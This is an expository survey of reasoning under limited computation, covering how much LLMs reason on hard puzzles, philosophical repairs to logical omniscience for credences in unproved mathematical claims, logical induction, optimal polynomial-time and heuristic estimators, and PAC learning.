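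Language models sometimes reason less when a puzzle gets harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which becomes harder with each added disc. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the difficulty at which they began to fail completely. Then they reasoned less, although they had tokens left.

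Critics pointed out that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution, and that writing out every move for a large tower could exceed a model's output limit. The drop in effort may also not be a mistake. By De Sabbata's formula, a model should reason at length only where reasoning helps, so it should spend as little on a hopeless problem as on a trivial one. A good test therefore has to measure how much the answer would improve with more reasoning, as the chess study did, and not just how hard the question is.

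### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning for longer can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues tested models on questions with distracting details. One type of question asks how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, but also gives a probability that the fruits are particular varieties. Claude models, including Claude Opus 4, became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted, but tended to apply familiar solutions to questions that only looked familiar.

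Gema and colleagues asked for different amounts of reasoning on the same questions, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just a result of hard questions leading to both long reasoning and wrong answers. But they designed the questions to expose this weakness, so their results don't show how often it affects ordinary use. The results also don't show whether newer models share it.

A decline like this is consistent with the proof that the expected value of a computation, ignoring the time and resources it takes, is never negative, because the proof assumes that the agent makes good use of what it computes. A model violates that assumption if it gives more weight to an irrelevant probability each time it mentions it, like the person who gets gloomier the longer they brood. A bad start can have a similar effect. Oh and Gobet report a 2025 finding that models lost nearly 20% of their performance when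 they began with a poor approach, and that further reasoning rarely made up the loss.

Models that act as agents, reading files and using tools, can waste effort in other ways. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spends several minutes re-reading a website's files before replacing one icon. They propose that an agent first estimate what a task requires, try the smallest plan that could work, and look further only if a check fails. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this approach completed every task and cost 85% less than the strongest of the more cautious methods they compared it with.

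The simulator assumes that the agent can always make the edit once it has the right files, so this figure does not measure the saving for any real model. Yin and Feng also tested GPT-4o on a real software library and ran the project's own tests on each edit. The model read more than it needed to, but the waste was smaller than in the simulator.

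## Degrees of belief in unproved mathematical claims

Anyone deciding whether to keep working on a mathematical question needs credences between 0 and 1 in claims that are already either provable or refutable. For example, someone who has never looked up the digits of pi might have a credence of 0.1 that the millionth decimal digit is 7, because they have no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits.

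The digit is 1, and a laptop can compute it in about a second. As with the remote digit in the bet, the axioms require anyone certain of arithmetic and the definition of pi to be certain of the correct digit too. They therefore forbid a credence of 0.1 in 7, which would leave at most 0.9 for the correct digit.

The case for 0.1 depends on the probability axioms, so it fails under the simplest response, which is to drop those axioms for mathematical claims. If there is no reason to favour any digit, all ten should get the same credence, but that credence could be 0.3. It has to be 0.1 only because the axioms require the ten credences to add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in each digit would pay 3 for ten tickets, one for each digit, when exactly one of them pays 1. The seller would make a profit of 2 without knowing anything about pi.

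Without the axioms, someone could also acceptably have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 and 0.05 that it is odd, even though 7 is odd. The usual proof of Bayes' theorem, which relates a claim's probability given some evidence to the evidence's probability given the claim, would also fail. A good repair therefore has to allow giving every digit a credence of 0.1 but rule out giving every digit 0.3.

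### Letting thought change credences

Good kept the probability axioms but changed when they apply. Normally, if H implies E, the credence in E given H must be 1. For Good's dynamic probabilities, this holds only once the person has seen that E follows from H. Before the computation, each possible value of the digit can have a credence of 0.1. Afterwards, the credence that the digit is 1 rises to 1 and the other credences fall to 0, although the person has observed nothing new about the world.

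This requirement fits the student who grows more confident with each row of a truth table. But it doesn't determine what a person ought to have seen, so someone who never thinks about a question can't violate it.

Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, counts something as personally possible if the person doesn't know that it is false. The digit then has ten possible values, although only one is logically possible. He argued that people aren't at fault for losing to a bookmaker who knows every logical truth, but are at fault for losing to one who knows no more than they do. The second bookmaker can profit from credences of 0.3 in every digit but not from credences of 0.1, so this repair correctly faults only the credences of 0.3.

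Hacking deliberately set no minimum for what a person must work out, so someone can know that P is true and that P implies Q, yet treat Q as possibly false. He feared that any rule against this would "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that people would then count as rational as long as they hadn't noticed their incoherence, however obvious it was.

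### Learning what a theory explains

In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity implies a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years, but it still seemed to be strong evidence for the theory. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that it is hard to explain in Bayesian terms how known facts can support a new theory. If the drift already has a credence of 1, conditioning on it doesn't change the credence of the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

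Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein's discovery was the logical connection between the theory, H, and the drift, E. He treated "H entails E" as a basic sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining", so that a person can be unsure of it and then learn it. Pettigrew explains that the weaker sentence "if H, then E" wouldn't work, because someone who is certain of E is already certain of that sentence and so can't learn it.

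Suppose a physicist is certain of E and has these credences:

| | H entails E | H doesn't entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The credence in H starts at 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. After the physicist learns that H entails E, it rises to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. The rise depends on the numbers in the table. If the top row were 0.08 and 0.12 and the bottom row 0.32 and 0.48, the credence in H would stay at 0.2.

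In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey added conditions under which the credence must rise. Suppose the physicist thinks H is equally likely to predict the drift or to predict no drift, and suppose that learning only that H predicts one or the other would leave the credence in H at 0.2. The drift exists, so if H predicts no drift, H is false and the credence in it is 0. The credences in the two cases must average 0.2, so the credence in H given that it predicts the drift must be 0.4.

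Garber's approach also permits a credence of 0.1 in each digit, because "arithmetic entails that the digit is 7" can be another basic sentence. He limits the person's language to the sentences that matter for the problem. He still requires certainty in every truth of propositional logic that these sentences can express, and Eells objected that some of these truths are extremely complex.

Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also limits the language, but more strictly. It requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences, and an implication constrains a person's credences only if its proof stays within that set. A person's set might include the ten claims about the digit and the fact that exactly one is true, but not the intermediate results of computing pi. The person may then give each claim a credence of 0.1, but not 0.3. Once the person adds the intermediate results, the set contains a proof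 that the digit is 1, and a credence of 0.1 in each claim is no longer acceptable.

Gaifman's requirement is easier to meet, since a proof that uses only sentences from a set of 300, without repeating any, has at most 300 lines. The difficulty is choosing which sentences to include. People can meet the requirement and still avoid an unwelcome conclusion by leaving out a sentence that would connect that conclusion to what they already accept.

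### Pettigrew's argument for a weaker norm

The Dutch book argument seemed to show that everyone should be logically omniscient. So did an argument from accuracy, which holds that credences are irrational if others would be more accurate in every possible world. Pettigrew argues that both arguments, properly understood, support only a weaker norm:

1. Both arguments count credences as irrational because some alternative is better in every relevant world.
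2. Choosing the worse option is irrational only if the alternative is better in every world the person hasn't yet ruled out.
3. So the relevant worlds are the ones the person hasn't ruled out.
4. By theorems of de Finetti and others, no alternative is better in all of those worlds exactly when the credences are a weighted average of the truth values in them (1 for true and 0 for false).
5. So the arguments require only credences that are such an average.

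Pettigrew calls this norm Personal Probabilism. For the millionth digit, the total squared error of the ten credences shows what it requires:

| Credences | Error if the digit is 1 | Error if the digit is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every digit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 in every digit | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 in "the digit is 1", 0 in the rest | 0 | 2 |

Credences of 0.3 in each possible digit do worse than credences of 0.1 in each, whatever the digit is, so the norm forbids them. Certainty that the digit is 1 does better than credences of 0.1 in the only logically possible case, where the digit is 1, but a person who hasn't ruled out 7 can't tell that.

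The norm becomes stricter as the person works more out. Suppose A is the claim that the digit is 7, B that it is 8, and C that its square is between 40 and 70. Only 7 and 8 have squares in that range, so C is true exactly when A or B is. Someone with credences of 0.1 in A and 0.1 in B faces these limits on C, following an example of Pettigrew's:

| What the person has worked out | Combinations of truth values left | Credence allowed in C |
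|---|---|---|
| No connection between the claims | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| C is true exactly when A or B is | 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | 0.2 |

Pettigrew also gives a rule for when a person rules out worlds by learning a sentence in which they never had a credence. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 1/4 in one conjecture, 2/3 in another and 3/4 that at least one of them is true. These figures imply weights of 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for only the first, 6/12 for only the second and 3/12 for neither. If the mathematician then proves that the conjectures can't both be true, the rule removes the first weight and rescales the others to add up to 1. The three credences become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7.

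### Does the argument work?

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Pettigrew defends it by considering stricter standards. If only the actual world mattered, anyone who lost a fair bet would have been irrational to take it. A standard that considers every way the world could really have been is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so nothing could have been true of one and false of the other, but someone who doesn't know this isn't irrational. If ignorance excuses people in these cases, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also excuse people who haven't finished a calculation.

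Defenders of logical omniscience can argue that coherence is an ideal for grading credences, and Pettigrew's argument doesn't refute this. This defence is better than arguing that logic is special because anyone can discover its truths by thinking, since thinking takes time, just as observing does.

Sinan Dogramaci worries that such a norm is empty, since any claim might be one that somebody hasn't ruled out. Pettigrew replies that the norm still requires something of each person. For example, a logic teacher who has proved a formula many times must be certain of it, and would violate the norm if a lapse left them with a credence of 0.5 in it.

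A harder problem is that people can rule out worlds one step at a time without noticing what is left. Suppose the host in the party puzzle hears a fourth rule, that Bob comes only if Ann does. The only remaining guest list is Ann and Cara. If hearing a rule eliminates every list that breaks it, the norm immediately requires the host to be certain that Ann is coming. That is reasonable with three guests, but with hundreds of guests and rules, the host may not have time to find the one remaining list.

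Pettigrew answers a similar objection by claiming that a person can't rule out every world in which a claim is false without realising they have done so. The host seems to be a counterexample. One could say that a rule excludes only the lists the host has checked against it. The norm would then be achievable, but a host who had never combined two simple rules wouldn't violate it.

### When failing to think is a fault

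Pettigrew agrees that people can be at fault for not reasoning, and follows Hacking in using Good's theorem on the value of information to explain when. Suppose someone with a laptop will win £10 for correctly naming the millionth digit of pi. Guessing wins £1 on average, while computing the digit first takes a second and wins £10, so it would be foolish to guess. They would be at fault for guessing without computing the digit, even though their credence of 0.1 in each possible answer was acceptable.

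This explains why people are less forgiving about simple logical truths, which take little effort to check, and why a teacher has less excuse than a student. It also explains why an agent that could think without using time or resources should know all of logic but not everything about the world. Such an agent would have no reason to leave a digit uncomputed, but making observations might still take time or resources.

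The weakness is that people judge the value of thinking by their own credences, so the more overconfident they are, the less reason they have to check. Someone with an unfounded credence of 0.99 that the digit is 7 expects to win £9.90 by saying so. By their own estimate, computing the digit would gain them only 10p, so they may reasonably skip it if it would take more than 10p worth of effort.

### Easy steps add up

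Several of these repairs have one of two problems, which are clearest in theories of impossible worlds. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed that the situations a person treats as possible can include logically impossible ones. Someone can then accept the axioms of arithmetic and still doubt Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, even if the axioms imply it.

If impossible worlds can contain any set of sentences, a person can believe "it is raining" and doubt "it is raining or snowing" without breaking any rule of the theory. If these worlds must obey a weaker logic, the person has to know everything that follows in that logic, which is also too much for a human.

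Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* why the natural compromise of requiring only the easy inferences fails. Suppose A implies B, and a world contains A but not B. A proof leads from A to B through a series of simple steps, so the world must contain the premises of some step but not its conclusion, which violates an easy inference. A world that obeys every easy inference must therefore obey all of logic. Similarly, the millionth digit of pi can be computed through additions and multiplications that a child could check, so a person who had to accept every simple step would have to know the digit.

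Logics of awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed in the 1980s, limit knowledge differently. In these logics, a person knows a claim only if it is true in every world they consider possible and they are aware of it. This works well for someone who has never thought of a claim. But Halpern and Pucella (2007) show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that all the probability axioms still hold when probabilities are added to this model. The digit is 1 in every possible world, so the probability of 7 is 0, whether or not the person is aware of the claim.

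If impossible worlds are unrestricted, probabilities only have to be between 0 and 1. Halpern and Pucella suggest filtering the worlds with a simple test. If someone wonders which of k numbers are prime, there are 2ᵏ combinations of answers, only one of which is logically possible. A quick test can remove the combinations in which 3 isn't prime, but it can't settle whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime. A test with more resources can remove more combinations. This approach avoids omniscience by limiting the person's computation, and doesn't require them to accept every easy inference.

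### Counting steps of inference

Skipper and Bjerring limit their agent to n inference steps, each applying a rule from a fixed set. For example, "Ann and Bob are coming, and so is Cara" implies "Ann and Bob are coming" in one step and "Ann is coming" in two. An agent limited to one step can infer the second sentence from the first and the third from the second, but not the third from the first.

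Skipper and Bjerring place no restrictions on impossible worlds, and model reasoning as adding sentences to them. Suppose worlds with a total probability of 0.7 contain "it is raining", but no world contains "it is raining or snowing". The agent's credence is then 0.7 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. One step of reasoning can add the second sentence to every world that contains the first, which raises the agent's credence in the second to 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A within n steps, some reasoning of that length brings the credence in B up to at least the original credence in A. If a claim is provable without premises within n steps, the agent can become certain of it.

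An agent that can take only a thousand steps may therefore keep its credence of 0.1 in each possible digit, because computing the digit takes far more steps, while an agent that can take enough steps can become certain that the digit is 1. The usual definition of conditional probability fails because a world can contain A and B without containing the sentence "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring instead define the credence in A given B as the probability of the worlds that contain both sentences divided by the probability of the worlds that contain B, which preserves Bayes' theorem.

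Under their definitions, however, reasoning adds sentences to worlds but never removes a sentence or a world, and the worlds keep their probabilities. Thinking can therefore raise a credence but never lower it. After computing the digit, the agent can be certain that it is 1 and still have a credence of 0.1 that it is 7, because the worlds that included "the digit is 7" now also include "the digit is 1". To fix this, the agent would have to discard worlds in which it has found a contradiction and rescale the probabilities of the rest, much as Pettigrew's agent does. Pettigrew regards the two accounts as complementary, since theirs describes how a person reaches a logical conclusion and his describes what to do with it.

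Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the account describes what agents can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply with Harman's point that an agent shouldn't clutter its mind by making every inference within its reach. But that doesn't excuse an agent that has a credence of 0.7 in "rain" and 0.2 in "rain or snow" and is about to bet on both.

### Why 0.1 and not 0.91?

Personal Probabilism allows a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of pi, but it also allows 0.91 in 7 and 0.01 in each of the others. Those credences add up to 1 too, and a bookmaker who knows no more about pi can't be sure of profiting from them. They still look like a mistake. Of the first million decimal digits of pi, 99,800 are 7s. Someone who gave 7 a credence of 0.1 at every position would have an average squared error of 0.09, while someone who gave it 0.91 would average 0.75.

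But coherence at a single moment doesn't rule out a person having a credence of 0.91 at the millionth position and 0.1 everywhere else. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, develops a model of fair bets on unproved claims that combines probability with the theory of algorithms. He relates the model to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a theorem only with high probability, and argues that such proofs would inevitably be subjective. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, study a process that keeps revising its credences, and ask whether it learns the patterns in mathematical claims over time.

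## Logical induction: beliefs no fast betting strategy can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues build on Hacking's idea that people are at fault only for losing to a bookmaker who knows no more than they do. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices at which anyone may buy or sell, and require only that no *fast* strategy can keep making money by trading at those prices.

### Shares in mathematical sentences

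In the model, each sentence of a formal language has a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices each day and has to trade at them. A theorem prover adds to a public list of proved sentences over time. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

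A trader is a rule that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. It must compute its orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, so it has more time each day. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader can't buy a full share at every price below 0.5 and sell one at 0.5, but it can switch from buying to selling over a range of prices around 0.5, however narrow.

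To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false. A labelling, or world, is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on the prover's list that day true and treats "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30, for 5 in total. If A and B could both be false, the trader's net worth could be as low as −5. Once the prover lists "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 ahead, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

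A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader computable in polynomial time exploits the prices, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. A tighter limit on the traders would give a weaker standard that takes less computation to meet.

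### A trader that profits from mispriced digits

Suppose that on each day n the reasoner sets a price of 0.3 for the sentence "the 10ⁿ-th binary digit of pi is odd", which is true if the digit is 1. On day 100, this is the digit from the original bet. The sentence is quick to write down, but no known method finds the digit in a number of steps polynomial in n.

A trader can buy one share, wait until the prover settles that digit, and then buy a share in the current day's sentence. Each share gains 0.7 if the digit is odd and loses 0.3 if it is even. If the first six digits are even, even, odd, even, odd and odd, the trader's running total is −0.3, −0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. If half of the digits are odd in the long run, the trader gains 0.2 per share on average, or about 20 after 100 shares. Because the total eventually rises without limit, it also has a lowest point, so the trader exploits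 the prices.

The trader has to wait because remote digits take so long to settle. If it bought a share every day, it might soon hold 1,000 unsettled shares. In some plausible world they would all be worthless and the trader would lose 300, and this possible loss would keep growing. The trader would fail the condition that its possible losses stay bounded, however well its bets actually turned out.

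The same approach works if the price varies. A trader could buy a full share at 0.40 or less, nothing at 0.45 or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It gains at least 0.05 per share on average, so it exploits the market if the price is 0.40 or less on infinitely many days. Similar traders can profit from any other lasting gap below 0.5, and traders that sell can profit from a gap above it. A logical inductor's price for the day's digit must therefore approach 0.5. After the prover settles a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

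This argument requires the digits to be pseudorandom, meaning here that half of them are odd over any infinite selection of days that a fast rule can pick out, even a rule that looks at the prices. Otherwise the trader might happen to buy mostly on days when the digit is even.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that computes the prices. On day n, it does the following:

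1. It lists traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. Every fast trader appears somewhere on this list, and the first n take part on day n.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down a copy's order if the copy could otherwise lose more than its budget in a plausible world.
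3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's order gains at most 1/2ⁿ in any world.

The fourth step keeps the combined trader's total gains over all days below 1, so the combined trader can't exploit the prices. No individual trader can either. Suppose the third trader on the list could make unlimited gains without ever losing as much as 4. Its copy with a budget of 4 has a weight of 1/128, so once that copy had gained 1,280 in some plausible world, it would contribute 10 to the combined trader. The other copies could reduce that by at most 2. The combined trader would then be at least 8 ahead, which the fourth step rules out.

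The difficulty is that the order and the prices depend on each other. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the current price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the trader buys 0.8 − 2p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling. At 0.3 it buys 0.2 shares, so the rule raises the price to 0.5. At 0.4 it buys nothing, so the price doesn't change.

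With many sentences, the trader's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The prices of k sentences are a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous rule from such a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, which the rule doesn't move. Here the rule raises the price of each sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of each one it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, any sentence the trader buys is priced at 1 and any it sells is priced at 0, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

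Traders must respond continuously to prices, because a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling could profit whatever the price was. For example, it could bet on the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5" by buying a share at every price below 0.5 and selling one at every other price. A trader that moves continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price, so it makes no profit there.

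### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence therefore settles to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle. By similar arguments, the limiting prices obey the probability axioms and every theorem's price approaches 1.

That alone is a weak result, because a reasoner that priced every sentence at 0 and changed the price to 1 when a proof appeared would also end up with 1 for every theorem. The more interesting results concern prices before the proofs appear.

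Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes 10ⁿ days. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. On each day n, a trader could buy a share in the n-th sentence if it costs less than 0.9, wait for the proof, and gain more than 0.1. The price of the n-th sentence on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, even though the proof is still almost 10ⁿ days away. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a fast method can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

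Prices also become consistent with the logical relations between sentences whose truth remains unclear. For the same program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must approach a total of 1. Similarly, a reasoner can't keep pricing each of the ten possible values of a decimal digit of pi at 0.3. It also can't keep pricing 7 at 0.91 and each of the other values at 0.01, although Pettigrew's norm allows this. If the digits far into pi's decimal expansion are pseudorandom, each price must approach 0.1.

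Good prices can still look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single remote digit determines whether the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. If nobody can predict the digits, 0.5 is the right price for each new sentence. Yet the share of true sentences so far is at least 90% after each true cluster and at most 10% after each false one. They prove that a logical inductor's prices still approach 0.5 if the digits are hard enough to predict.

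A reasoner's price for a sentence must also approach the price it expects the sentence to have later. Suppose the price is 0.5 today, but the reasoner's prices for claims about its future prices imply an average of 0.8 next month. Roughly speaking, a trader could buy now, sell next month and expect to gain 0.3. If such gaps kept appearing, a trader could exploit them, so they must shrink. Similarly, the reasoner's current credence in a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, must eventually be about 0.95 or more. This is close to the condition under which Skyrms showed that an agent never expects to lose by thinking when thinking uses no resources.

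The result has to allow for sentences such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.8". Traders would buy this sentence if its price were clearly below 0.8, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above 0.8, since it would then be false. The price therefore approaches 0.8, so closely that no fast trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. But anyone who supposes the price will be exactly 0.8 should conclude that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by using a gradual threshold for the later price instead of a sharp one.

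Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one fell towards 0, a trader could buy a share at 0.5, another at 0.25, another at 0.125 and so on. It would spend at most 1 in total but own more and more shares, and because the sentence would remain true in some plausible world, the trader's possible winnings would have no limit. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, although the price of "no proof of a contradiction has fewer than 10ⁿ characters" does as n grows.

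### Guarantees that hold only eventually

All of these results describe the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. It could price every sentence at 0 on day 23. On day 17, it could price "A and B" at 0.12 and B alone at 0.01, even though "A and B" can't be more probable than B. The criterion excludes only mistakes that keep recurring, so it allows a reasoner to have a credence of 0.91 today that the millionth digit of pi is 7, if the reasoner corrects it later.

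It also doesn't specify how long the corrections take. Suppose settling the 10ⁿ-th digit of pi takes 10ⁿ days. The patient trader would buy its first share on day 1, and that share would settle on day 10. It would then buy a share in the 10¹⁰-th digit, which would take about 27 million years to settle. The third share would settle on a day whose number has about ten billion digits. Other traders could correct the price sooner, but the theorem doesn't specify how soon.

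No program can compute a general bound for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. Such a bound would give, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline by which the price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so it would miss the deadline for some margin. A program could then decide whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but no program can decide this for such a theory.

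The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It simulates a growing list of traders, each with its own time limit, and finds its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but which has influenced practical methods. The aim was a standard for limited reasoners, but the algorithm withstands fast traders only by using much more computation than any of them, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can withstand traders with equal resources.

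The algorithm also doesn't decide which questions deserve attention. Its price for the digit in the original bet might be close to 0.5 by day 100, but it doesn't work out whether computing the digit is worth the effort, which was Savage's question.

Some limits apply to any algorithm. As a reasoner checks more and more cases of a true claim about all whole numbers, one might want it to become certain of the claim in the end. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable process can always do this and also have credences that are coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses such limits for computable theories of inductive reasoning. Still, many features of good mathematical judgment follow from the single requirement that defines logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

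### Doing well on an average question

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), replace the market with a probability distribution over questions. Let f(x) be the right answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A fast method P is an optimal estimator if, for every other fast method Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + δ(n),

where x is a random question of size n and δ(n) is an allowance that shrinks towards 0 as n grows. No fast method can then have a noticeably lower average squared error on large questions.

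Suppose each question is whether a random whole number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. Near N, about one number in ln N is prime, which here is about 1 in 230. A fast method can check whether a number is even, so it can do better than assigning every number a probability of 1/230 by assigning 0 to even numbers and 1/115 to odd ones. No fast method can improve on an optimal estimator in this way, because the estimator's errors are almost uncorrelated with anything a fast method can compute from the question.

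In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator for primality has to give answers close to 0 or 1 almost every time. For remote binary digits of pi, the optimal answer is 0.5 if no fast method beats guessing.

Kosoy and Appel show that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. For example, adding optimal estimates of two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum. But an optimal estimator can be badly wrong about a particular question if similar questions rarely come up. Its guarantee, like that of a logical inductor, applies only as n grows. The guarantee also depends on a choice of distribution over questions, and a mathematician who wonders about a single conjecture may have no obvious set of questions to place it in.

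### Presuming independence

A simple argument gives roughly the same figure as 1 in 230 without counting any primes. A number is prime if no prime up to its square root divides it. Half of all numbers aren't divisible by 2, two thirds aren't divisible by 3 and four fifths aren't divisible by 5. If these properties were independent, multiplying the fractions for every prime up to the square root would give the share of numbers that are prime. For numbers near 10¹⁰⁰, the product is about 1 in 205, which is about 12% too high because the properties aren't quite independent.

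In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise. They propose a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and produces an estimate. The estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are connected, a principle they credit to a 2012 discussion by the mathematician Terence Tao.

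Consider the chance that a number n near 10¹⁰⁰ and the number n + 2 are both prime. Presuming independence, one can square 1/230. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so if one isn't divisible by 2, neither is the other. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect, since at most one of the two numbers can be a multiple of 3 and this leaves fewer pairs in which neither is. Each connection changes the estimate:

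| Connections taken into account | Estimated chance that both are prime |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 53,000 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 1 in 26,500 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 1 in 35,300 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 1 in 40,200 |

The last figure agrees with an unproved conjecture by Hardy and John Littlewood. Nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. Unlike a proof, each estimate in the table could be revised in light of a new argument. The method also differs from testing a random sample of pairs, which might suggest a similar figure but wouldn't explain it.

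The table also shows that someone who wanted a high estimate could get one by stopping after divisibility by 2, which makes such pairs look about 50% more common than the final figure does. The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is whether any heuristic estimator can capture the sound uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. The simple attempt they describe is inadequate.

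Later work has looked for conditions that a good estimator should meet. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers such conditions for circuits that compute with true and false. They include respect for proofs, which means that a proof about a quantity constrains its estimate, and linearity, which means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments would raise an estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher. Over time, logical inductors meet a similar condition for their future prices, and no fast method can predict the errors of Kosoy and Appel's estimators.

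The probability a logical inductor gives a digit of pi becomes reasonable only after traders have had time to profit from earlier mistakes. But a working heuristic estimator could rule out a credence of 0.91 that the millionth digit is 7 from the first day, because no argument connects that position with 7.

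## What a learner with limited computation can extract from data

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret seed of 128 random bits into a million bits. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. There are 2¹²⁸ equally likely seeds, and the seed determines the output, so the million bits have at most 128 bits of entropy.

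An observer with unlimited computation could read the first 150 bits, try every seed, almost certainly find only one that fits, and then predict the rest. Trying every seed at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. To an observer who can't do that search, the output is as unpredictable as a million coin tosses. Shannon's measure describes what an observer with unlimited computation can learn from data, so a learner with limited computation needs a different measure.

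### Learning a rule quickly

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made speed part of the definition of learning. A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule and must produce a program that classifies new ones. In the general form of his model, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a class of rules is learnable if a single method works for every rule in the class and every probability distribution over examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method must produce a program with an error rate below ε. The method's running time may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

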